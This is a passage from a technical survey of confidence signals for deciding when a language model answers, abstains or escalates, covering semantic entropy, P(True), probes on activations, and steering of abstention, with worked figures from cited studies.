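A temperature T above 1 flattens the probabilities. If two options have scores that differ by 3, the favoured one gets 95% at T = 1 and 77% at T = 2.5. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that T = 2.5 largely repaired a chat model's calibration on three evaluations. This adjustment helps a gate whose threshold comes from a cost formula, but not one with a fitted threshold when the choice is between two options.

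### Entropy over meanings

Token probabilities mix doubt about the facts with freedom in the wording. "Paris" and "It's Paris" share the probability between them, although a model that wavers between the two has no doubt about the capital of France. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, remove the effect of wording by grouping answers that mean the same thing. They sample ten answers and ask a language model whether each answer implies the other, given the question. Answers that imply each other go into one cluster. The semantic entropy is then

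H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability of cluster c. An operator with access to token probabilities can add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster and rescale the totals to sum to 1. An operator without them can use the share of samples in each cluster, which Farquhar and colleagues found works about as well.

Suppose ten samples fall into clusters of 6, 3 and 1. With natural logarithms,

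H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

The entropy would be 0 if all ten samples agreed and ln 10, or 2.30, if they all differed. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.39 in this example.

Suppose the operator has fitted an entropy threshold of 0.6. The entropy in this example is 0.90, so the gate withholds the answer and either abstains or passes the question on. It would release an answer after an 8–2 split (0.50) but not after a 7–3 split (0.61). A simpler gate could use the share of samples in the largest cluster, which is 60% here. That share would be the same if the other four samples gave four different answers, but the entropy would rise to 1.23.

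The result depends on how the clustering treats nearly equivalent answers. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The clustering put these answers in separate groups, so a correct answer looked unreliable.

Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. The models were versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral from 2023. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies into separate claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to them. This also worked, but it needs many model calls for one paragraph.

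### P(True), between a report and a signal

Kadavath and colleagues sampled an answer from a model, then showed the model the question with this "proposed answer" and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True".

P(True) resembles a self-report because the model has to judge its answer on request, and the result can depend on the wording of the request. But the operator reads a probability instead of the model's written verdict. The model would most likely write "True" both for an answer with a P(True) of 55% and for one with 95%, so a gate based only on the written word couldn't distinguish them.

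Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved its calibration more than its ranking of answers. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them helped more, at least on tasks with short answers. P(True) then partly measures agreement, because the model can compare the samples. Farquhar and colleagues included both examples and samples in their version, and it still averaged only 0.698, although it seemed to improve with model size.

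*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses another hybrid, which takes the probabilities of the digits in a stated confidence. Suppose the first decimal digit has a 0.7 probability of being 9 and a 0.3 probability of being 6. The model will probably report 0.9 or higher. Averaging over both digits, using the midpoint of each digit's range, gives 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.86. This recovers differences in confidence that are lost when the model writes nearly the same number every time.

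Both hybrids are awkward to use with reasoning models, which may write reasoning or formatting tokens before the verdict. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) computes P(True) from the 20 most likely tokens at the verdict and needs a fallback when one of the two options isn't among them.

### Cost and access

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | None |
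| P(True) | Token probabilities at the verdict | One short call |
| Agreement, or semantic entropy from counts | Text only | Several more full answers, plus calls to compare free-form answers |
| Semantic entropy from probabilities | Text and token probabilities | Same as from counts |

Some closed models expose token probabilities. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) uses them to predict reasoning failures in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sampling works with any model, but ten samples cost about ten times as much as one. Running them in parallel limits the delay but doesn't lower the cost, and with a reasoning model the operator pays for a full chain of reasoning in every sample.

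### Calibration and resolution on the same questions

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement among ten samples, and a probe. They fixed their hypotheses and pass criteria in advance. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on factual questions and mathematics, and recalibrated the signals for each combination of model and task.

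They had predicted that agreement would be the best calibrated, but the expected calibration errors were 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for agreement, too close to tell apart. Those figures come from different sets of questions, however, because some signals were missing or failed validity checks in some combinations. On the 842 questions that had all three signals, agreement was the worst calibrated and still the most useful:

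| Signal | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. After sorting answers into bins by confidence, it splits (approximately) into three parts:

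Brier score = reliability − resolution + a(1 − a).

Here a is the overall accuracy. Reliability is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over the bins, so despite its name a low value is good. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between bins:

resolution = Σ (n_k/n) × (a_k − a)²,

where n_k of the n answers fall in bin k and a share a_k of them are right.

The models got 28% of these questions right. A signal that gave every answer the same confidence would have a resolution of zero. If a signal split the answers into two equal groups, one 48% right and the other 8% right, its resolution would be 0.2² = 0.04. A perfect signal would have a resolution of 0.28 × 0.72, or about 0.20. Stated confidence achieved about 16% of that maximum, and agreement between samples achieved about 31%.

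A gate needs resolution as well as discrimination, because refitting the threshold can't make up for a lack of either. Stated confidence was well calibrated here because it stayed close to the average accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, it never rose above 50%, even after recalibration, so a gate with a 75% threshold would have withheld every answer in those nine.

Within a single task, the advantage of agreement is probably more than twofold. Recalibrating by task gives every signal some resolution just from the difference between easy and hard tasks, which makes the signals look more alike. But Ghosh and colleagues tested only small models, none of them trained to reason.

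### Errors that repeat in every sample

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the semantic entropy is zero and the gate lets the answer through. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors and claim to detect only confabulations, which are wrong answers that are arbitrary and so change from one sample to the next.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, isolated the repeated errors. They took 15 samples per question and called an error self-consistent if every sample meant the same as the model's main answer. They then measured how well each signal separated right answers from self-consistent errors, and from errors that varied. The ranges cover four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on two datasets:

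| Signal | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

The result for semantic entropy is almost true by definition, since a right answer can't show more agreement than a unanimous error. The weakness of token probability is more informative. A model that always gives the same answer also tends to give it a high probability, so using both signals adds little protection against these errors.

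Larger models don't solve the problem. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, and so made up a growing share of the remaining errors. Using a different model helps more. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

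Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorts hallucinations by which of the two signals could detect them. The name comes from the initials of the four types:

| | Answer varies between samples | Same answer in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Drift: agreement detects it | Entrenched: neither detects it |
| Low token probability | Confabulation: both detect it | Knotted: token probability detects it |

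Only a separate judge, preferably a model with different training data, has a chance of detecting an Entrenched error. Chauhan sets the cut-offs between the types separately for each model and dataset.

Chauhan tested Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On questions about obscure people and things, 38–50% of answers fell in the Confabulation cell, more than in any other, as the scheme predicts. The models did much worse on unanswerable questions, fabricating answers to 88–93% of them, and even the best agreement, token-probability and judge scores had AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.59. GPT-4o's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.33, so its fabrications tended to score higher than its acceptable replies.

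Chauhan attributes this to confident fabrications that repeat in every sample. This explanation fits Llama-3-8B, where 62% of the replies were in the Entrenched cell. It is unproven for GPT-4o and Gemini, because the agreement measure Chauhan used to sort their replies had the same value on every unanswerable question. Either way, a gate that relies on these signals would need a separate check for unanswerable questions, and Chauhan recommends running it before any scoring.

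### Answers that follow written reasoning

Token probabilities also become less informative once a model has reasoned its way to an answer. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call this effect implicit answer conditioning in *The Cost of Reasoning*. After a model has written "so the ruler shows 3 inches", the probability of the answer "3" mostly measures how well "3" fits that sentence.

They tested models that answer questions about images, and scored each signal with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for withholding answers at random and 1 for withholding them in the best possible order. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on visual mathematics problems:

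| Signal | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Version trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Welch and colleagues tested this explanation on 3,900 answers to general-knowledge questions about images. They masked every mention of the final answer in the reasoning, then recomputed that answer's probability. The rejection ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 they measured without reasoning, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. This is strong evidence that mentions of the answer inflate its probability. The test is harder to interpret on the mathematics problems because masking random tokens there made the ranking much worse.

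Agreement between samples doesn't always help. In a task of identifying pet breeds, prompting the model to reason lowered the ratio for agreement from 0.53 to 0.26.

In text-only reasoning models, stated confidence can also outperform agreement when it is averaged over several samples. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B on 17 tasks. In mathematics, stated confidence from one sample had an average AUROC of 0.71. With eight samples, stated confidence averaged over the samples that gave the majority answer reached 0.81, and agreement reached 0.79. The order was the same on average in other sciences and the humanities, but agreement did better on competition mathematics and law.

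This differs from the result of Ghosh and colleagues, probably because these models reason before stating their confidence. Podolak and Verma found that such reasoning makes the stated confidence more informative. Agreement is also very coarse with few samples, since two samples can only match or differ. The two signals work best together. In mathematics, their simple average reached 0.84 with two samples, higher than either signal alone with eight.

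Token probabilities may still be useful if the gate reads them during the reasoning instead of at the final answer. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) treats token-by-token uncertainty as a time series and reports that the profile of this series strongly predicts whether the final answer to a mathematics or logic problem is correct.

### Handing over during a task

An agent that can detect failure early can ask for help before finishing its attempt. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) proposes Bayesian self-escalation, in which a small "junior" model works on a task while the system keeps updating the probability that the junior model will succeed. If this probability falls too low, a stronger "senior" model takes over.

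The evidence is a signal such as the spread of the model's next-token probabilities. The system doesn't treat this signal as a confidence. It learns from past runs how common each value is in successes and in failures, and then applies Bayes' rule at every step:

new odds of success = old odds × P(signal | success) / P(signal | failure).

Suppose the junior model solves 60% of tasks, so the odds of success start at 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A signal value that is twice as common in failures as in successes halves the odds to 0.75, which is a 43% chance of success. A second such value lowers the chance to 27%. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signals are independent once the outcome is given. Signals from real tokens are not, so the system can count much of the same evidence twice.

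Let B be the current chance of success and q the chance that the senior model gets the task right. The escalation rule of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, extended to cover a fallible helper and the cost of the remaining steps, is then to hand over when

B < q − c_help/c_error + (cost of remaining steps)/c_error.

However, the formula only compares handing over now with never handing over. The junior model could also write a few more tokens and then decide with better evidence. Shaikh accounts for this by working backwards from the last token and comparing the cost of handing over at each step with the expected cost of continuing for one more step. Under the independence assumption, the best policy is still a threshold on B, but the threshold changes during the task.

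In Shaikh's simulation, the simple formula gave a threshold of 0.83 at the first token, above the starting belief of 0.60, and the system handed over 62% of tasks immediately. The thresholds calculated backwards stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last token, then rose to 0.75. With these thresholds, the system handed over only 40% of tasks and used less compute, and accuracy rose from 93.4% to 96.0%.

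These figures serve as a check on the mathematics but aren't evidence about language models, because the simulated signals were designed to satisfy the assumptions. The simulated senior model is also right 90% of the time regardless of task difficulty, which lets the combined system beat it. When Shaikh made 30% of the failures produce the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%, and the system asked for help less often.

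The test on real models is much narrower. Shaikh used Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B as the junior model and the 7B version as the senior one, on 257 short programming tasks. The system estimated the chance of success from running averages of three token-level signals and handed the task to the senior model when that estimate fell below a constant threshold. The thresholds calculated backwards therefore remain untested on real models.

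| Policy | Tasks solved | Tokens generated, relative to junior alone |
|---|---|---|
| Junior model alone | 62.3% | 1.00 |
| Junior model finishes, then least confident answers go to the senior | 75.0% | 1.41 |
| Handover during generation | 74.7% | 0.98 |

The senior model alone solved 80.9%. Handover during generation sent 37% of the tasks to the senior model, on average 29% of the way through the junior model's attempt. Stopping early saved tokens but relied on weaker evidence, since the AUROC of the estimate rose from 0.51 at the start of the attempt to 0.76 at the end. The token counts weight both models' tokens equally, but each token from the larger senior model costs more, so the real cost was almost certainly higher than that of running the junior model alone.

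Even perfect escalation would have solved only 83.3% of the tasks, because both models failed on 43 of them. The method also needs token probabilities while the model is still writing, and Shaikh notes that many commercial services return them only afterwards or not at all.

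## What it means to say that a model detects its own ignorance

Token probabilities and sampling agreement come from a model's output. A probe takes its signal from the activations instead, so an operator can run it before the model has written a word. When a probe succeeds, people often conclude that the model "knows what it doesn't know", but this phrase covers three separate claims:

- The activations contain information about the model's ignorance.
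- The model uses that information when it answers or abstains.
- The model can report that information when someone asks.

A successful probe shows only that the model's activations contain the information. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's choice changes. To show that the model can report it, they have to compare the activations with the model's replies to questions about its own knowledge. A model may contain a signal that it doesn't know the answer and still give one, as the models Nguyen and colleagues studied often did.

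### How a probe works

Suppose researchers want a probe for unanswerable questions. They start with a few hundred questions, each labelled as answerable or unanswerable. They run the model on each question and save the activations at one layer, usually at the last token of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole question but hasn't started its reply. They then fit a logistic regression,

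P(unanswerable) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations (2,048 numbers in the small model Qwen3-1.7B), w holds one weight for each of them, and b is a constant. Fitting means choosing w and b so that the formula gives high probabilities to the unanswerable questions and low ones to the rest. The probe is linear because it scores each question by a weighted sum of the activations. Finally, the researchers test it on new questions and report its accuracy or AUROC.

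With thousands of weights and only hundreds of examples, a probe can memorise its training questions. Testing on new questions exposes this. Another check is to shuffle the labels and train again. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) reports that the AUROC then fell to between 0.47 and 0.52, about what chance would give, so the method wasn't finding patterns where none existed.

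A probe may also be picking up the wording of the question, which is harder to rule out because the model computes its activations from the prompt, so they carry traces of its words. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) used 784 questions, most of them about events after the models' training data ended. Nearly all the questions about those events name a year, and classifiers that saw only features of the question could identify them with about 95% accuracy. A probe on Qwen3-1.7B reached 98%, only about 3 percentage points higher, so most of its accuracy could reflect features of the question rather than self-knowledge.

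Kazei therefore credits a probe only with its margin over the best of four classifiers that don't use the activations. On Qwen3-1.7B, the margin was 7.4 points for distinguishing upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers, but only 2.4 points for predicting whether an answer would be right. If a text classifier matches a probe, the activations may still contain more information, but the operator could build an equally good gate without them.

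### Answerable questions and correct answers

A probe that seems to detect ignorance may be measuring whether the question is answerable, whether its subject is familiar, or whether the model's answer is correct. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) separated answerability from correctness by testing five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes factual questions with unanswerable ones such as "Did we invent math or discover it?"

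The models got 28–42% of the answerable questions right. Wagner trained some classifiers on two measures of output confidence, the answer's mean log-probability and the entropy of its first token, and others on the activations. The ranges cover all five models:

| Signal | AUROC, right vs wrong answers | AUROC, answerable vs unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
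| Activations | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

Output confidence gave some indication of whether an answer was right but little indication of whether the question had one. The answerability probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions but barely distinguished those the model got right from those it got wrong. On Gemma 2 2B, its average standardised score was 0.90 for questions the model got right, 0.86 for those it got wrong, and −0.90 for unanswerable ones. Right and wrong answers shared a training label, but that doesn't fully explain their similar scores. When Wagner left the wrong answers out of training, the probe still scored them much more like right answers than like unanswerable questions.

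However, the figures of 0.97–0.99 are much weaker evidence than they seem. A classifier that only counts how often each word appears in the question reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the same task, because SelfAware's unanswerable questions come from different sources than its answerable ones and use different vocabulary.

Wagner tested for a signal beyond vocabulary using factual questions about real and invented countries. On Gemma 2 2B, the SelfAware probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.76, and a probe trained on the country questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware. Some of the signal carries over, but far less than the original scores suggest. Output confidence separated the country questions better than the probe did (0.90), which Wagner attributes to the model being less confident about names it recognises as fictional.

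Since output confidence and answerability catch different failures, Wagner proposes a gate with two thresholds, which releases an answer only if the question looks answerable and the output confidence is high. On Llama-3.1-8B, this gate released 12 of the 16 correct answers in the test sample, while a gate on output confidence alone released 5. Both gates met the same statistical limits on answering unanswerable questions (15%) and on releasing wrong answers (50%).

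Sixteen answers are too few for a precise comparison, and a gate that merged the two signals into one score kept 13. Separate thresholds are attractive in practice because an operator can respond differently to each failure, for instance by escalating when confidence is low but not when nobody could answer the question.

Activations also reveal more about correctness in some models than in others. On PopQA, a benchmark of questions about famous and obscure subjects, Kazei's probe beat the text classifiers by 25 points on Llama 3.2 3B, but by only 4 on Qwen3-1.7B and 6 on Qwen3-4B. Training might explain the difference, because Llama 3's developers taught it to refuse questions it had answered confidently and incorrectly. Qwen3-4B is the largest of the three models, so size can't be the explanation.

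### Familiar subjects

Even a probe trained on right and wrong answers may be detecting whether the model is recalling stored knowledge about a subject, rather than whether its answer is correct. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly reflect this recall. For example, a model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland, while a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago may write that he was born there. Both answers are wrong, but the model produces the one about Obama by much the same process as a correct answer.

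Cheang and colleagues had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. For each wrong completion, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the subject, and otherwise as unassociated. They then measured how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA:

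| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views contain nothing about the model's activations, yet they separated unassociated errors from correct answers almost as well as the probes did, so much of what the probes detect may be how well known the subject is. On associated errors, page views and token probability were no better than chance. The best probe beat chance, so the activations contain some information about truth, but not enough for a reliable gate.

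Part of this result follows from how associated errors are defined. They are the errors that depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does, so they had to resemble correct answers in at least that respect. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found the same resemblance when they disturbed the activations at the subject's name and at the last token, which their definition doesn't use.

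Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's errors overall and, going by the published shares, about 29% of its errors on the most viewed subjects. A probe could therefore catch most errors overall and still miss many on the subjects people ask about most. Sampling is unlikely to catch associated errors either, because the model concentrates its probability on a few answers, much as it does when it is right.

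Training the model to refuse has the same problem. After Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new ones. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new associated errors.

### Questions with false premises

The argument about recall concerns wrong answers to questions that have a right answer, but some questions rest on a false assumption. For these, probes detect something that output signals miss. Wagner tested this on 500 questions with false premises and 500 sound ones from CREPE, a dataset of real questions from the Reddit forum ELI5. Because both kinds come from the same forum, counting words separates them with an AUROC of only 0.59.

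Classifiers trained on output confidence scored 0.50–0.58, which means the models were about as confident when answering questions with false premises as when answering sound ones. Asking the models directly whether a question rested on a false premise gave 0.43–0.67. Trained probes reached 0.69–0.73. A simpler probe based on the difference between the average activations of the two classes reached 0.74–0.78.

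This is a real improvement over the output, though far below 0.97. It shows that a probe can find more than familiarity, and that the activations can indicate a problem with a question even when the model answers confidently. It doesn't refute Cheang and colleagues, because detecting a problem with a question doesn't require detecting whether a particular answer is true.

Wagner then used the probe to decide how the model should respond. When told to point out false assumptions, Llama-3.1-8B challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions, in one case claiming that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. When only the 35% of questions that the probe ranked most suspicious came with this instruction, the model challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. If the two kinds are equally common, the share of challenges that target a false premise rises from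 56% to 75%. When a random 35% of questions came with the instruction, the model challenged 26% of the false premises and 20% of the sound questions. The corrections were often unreliable. When all the false-premise questions came with the instruction, an automatic check confirmed a correct challenge for only 47% of them.

### Features for known and unknown names

None of these probes shows that a model uses the signal. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model does, using sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features chosen from a dictionary of thousands. The researchers asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

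Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. One of the features for unknown names was active on an invented Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine" but not on "Yellow Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues then steered the models by adding a feature's direction to the activations.

Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced its refusals of questions about unknown names. The removal is better evidence that the model normally uses this feature, because strengthening it meant adding a vector about twice as large as the activations themselves, which could have caused behaviour that doesn't otherwise occur. The feature came from autoencoders trained on the base model, so chat training probably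 reused an existing way of recognising names.

The features also affected how the model recalls facts. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced later parts of the model's attention to the name, even when the name was known. The features affected self-reports much less. When asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes", and changing the features shifted its answer only slightly. There is good evidence that the signal affects this model's refusals, but little evidence that the model can report the signal accurately.

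Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but features for known names suppress that default. It answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about the unknown Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, it consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, because recognition reflects familiarity with the name, whether or not the model knows the answer.

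Other models may have a different default. Kazei found that Qwen3-1.7B seems to answer by default. All 147 of its refusals were to questions about events after its training data ended, which suggests that it was responding to dates more than to a general sense of ignorance. Kazei found no feature that predicted when the model would answer incorrectly.

Kazei also pushed the activations along the direction that separated refusals from wrong answers. With a push slightly smaller than the activations, 97% of the replies that had been wrong now opened with typical refusal wording such as "As of", but only 30% ended as refusals. Forcing the opening words without changing the activations had about the same effect. The direction therefore controls how the reply begins, but most replies still go on to give an answer. Pushing along the direction for correctness had no comparable effect, so this experiment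 provides no evidence that the model uses information about correctness.

### A probe that decides when to ask

In October 2026, Kamiński and colleagues tested a probe as a live trigger for help-seeking. The probe scores the model's activations after each user message, and a gate converts the score into a probability that the request is still missing something. If the probability is at least 50%, the gate adds an instruction to ask one clarifying question about the most important missing detail. Otherwise the model replies as usual.

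In one conversation with Qwen3.5-9B, the user wants to know how much money a muffin sale will raise:

| New information | Probability that something is missing | Model's response |
|---|---|---|
| There are 6 trays | 0.995 | Asks how many muffins are on each tray |
| Each tray holds 12 | 0.793 | Asks for the price |
| Each muffin costs $2 | 0.345 | Answers $144, too early |
| A quarter go to charity | 0.403 | Corrects the answer to $108 |

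Before building the gate, Kamiński and colleagues used six open models to test how far such probes transfer between kinds of question. Probes trained on one set of mathematics problems with missing information worked on another set, with AUROCs of 0.77–0.97. Probes for questions that a supplied passage doesn't answer also transferred well between datasets (0.77–0.90).

But probes trained on SelfAware, where nobody knows the answer, scored only 0.46–0.57 on one of the mathematics sets. Models might represent the two situations differently, or the questions might only be worded differently. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the activations that word counts could predict, transfer improved considerably in three of the six models, but they don't settle which explanation is right.

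The single-question probes did not transfer to conversations. The team built 423 conversations in which the user reveals a task one piece at a time. At the layers where the probes normally work best, their AUROCs were only 0.20–0.55 in three of the four models. Probes that scored below 0.5 tended to rank incomplete requests as more complete than finished ones. Even at the best layer, a system relying on the probe would have stopped asking questions one or two turns too early in most conversations.

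Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached about 0.93, but position in the conversation alone does just as well, because requests become complete towards the end. Among conversations at the same turn, the probes scored 0.76–0.86 and a word-count classifier scored 0.79. The gate used probes trained on other conversations from the same set, so its results don't show that activations are needed.

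To test the gate, a simulated user answered the model's questions from the details it hadn't yet revealed. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed correctly:

| Policy | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Gate at random turns | 51.0 | 53.7 | 30.0 | 58.4 |
| Probe gate | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
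| Gate given the true labels | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
| Recap of all user messages before the final answer | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |

Compared with no gate, the probe gate improved results for Granite and Gemma, worsened them for Qwen, and made no clear difference for Ministral. It never beat the recap, which needs no probe. The result was negative by the criterion the researchers had set in advance.

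The models often failed to make good use of the clarifications, which was a larger problem than poor detection. The gate caught 68–90% of the incomplete turns, and 74–88% of its interventions came when information was missing, compared with 54–58% for the random gate. A gate that intervened on exactly the incomplete turns would have raised task completion by at most 8 percentage points.

Failing to notice that a turn was incomplete also did little harm in this test, because the user then supplied the remaining details and the model could correct itself, as it did with the muffins. An agent that had already deleted a file or sent a payment could not correct itself this way, so better detection may matter more for agents that take such actions.

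The team also used probes to trigger abstention on single questions, always training them on kinds of question other than the one being tested. This raised the share of correct behaviour from 32–43% to 52–61%, but a one-line instruction to abstain when unsure did better, at 58–66%. The main fault was the threshold, which for Qwen and Granite blocked answers to 94–99% of the mathematics problems and none of the passage questions, although the probes usually ranked questions within each set better than chance. An operator would need labelled examples from each kind of question to set the threshold properly.

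*What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) reports a similar gap between detecting a problem and fixing it. In its experiments on mathematics, a probe predicted fairly well whether a "student" model's final answer would be right, based on the model's activations before and after it wrote a question. When the predicted chance of a correct answer was low, the student asked a "teacher" its question and revised its work. These interventions were as likely to make a correct solution wrong as to correct a wrong one. In most of the experiments, the teacher was the same model as the student and had no extra information.

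## The model's own decision as the trigger

An operator can also let the model decide whether to answer. The prompt offers an "I don't know" option, or a way to pass the question on, and the model's choice is final. This works with any model and needs no token probabilities, repeated samples or activations. But the signal and the threshold are both inside the model, so the operator has to infer them from its choices.

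### Confidence and free choice

Kumaran and colleagues made the most detailed attempt at this inference in a four-phase experiment published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They turned SimpleQA into four-option questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and gave 1,000 of them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

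In the first phase, the models had to pick one of the four options. The measure of confidence was the probability of the chosen option, corrected by temperature scaling. Since the prompt offered no way to abstain, a decision to abstain couldn't have affected this measure.

The second phase added a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o now answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 56.6%. Kumaran and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to find out how abstention depended on the confidence from the first phase. With other predictors held constant, it has the form

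P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^((C − T)/τ)),

where C is the confidence, T is the implicit threshold at which the model abstains half the time, and τ sets how gradual the change is. For GPT-4o, T was about 77% and τ about 20 points. The model would therefore abstain on 73% of questions at 57% confidence, and still on 27% of them at 97% confidence. (The coefficients published for a simpler regression, with confidence as its only predictor, imply a threshold of 56%, so the 77% is a rough figure.)

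| Model | Accuracy when forced to answer | Share abstained | Accuracy on answered questions | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |

For GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times the effect of question difficulty, the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia, or the strongest measure of a question's topic and wording. But confidence alone still left most of the variation in abstention unexplained, scoring 0.106 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect.

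Abstaining also improved accuracy less than one might expect. GPT-4o gave about 34 fewer right answers and 23 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions than in the first phase. If a right answer earns 1 point, GPT-4o's mix of answering and abstaining scores higher than answering everything only when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.5 points, and higher than abstaining on everything only when the penalty is less than about 2.2 points.

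The thresholds also depend partly on the prompt, which warned that some questions might have no correct option and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry". Every question did have a correct option. A model that chose the fifth option may have been reporting that it saw no correct answer, which isn't quite the same as being unsure.

### Steering the decision

The second phase shows a correlation between confidence and abstention. To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma. For questions it had answered correctly, they calculated a margin by subtracting the probability of abstaining from the probability of the best answer. They then took the difference in average activations between 25 high-margin and 25 low-margin questions as a direction, and added it to the activations on 500 new questions at 1.5% to 6% of the activations' size. These additions were far smaller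 than the one Ferrando and colleagues used to make Gemma 2 refuse.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the answered questions was 59.2% with the low-confidence steering and 53.7% with the high-confidence steering.

They then used mediation analysis, which divides a cause's effect among the intermediate steps it passes through. They considered two routes from steering to abstention:

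- **Confidence.** Steering may move probability from the abstention option to the best answer.
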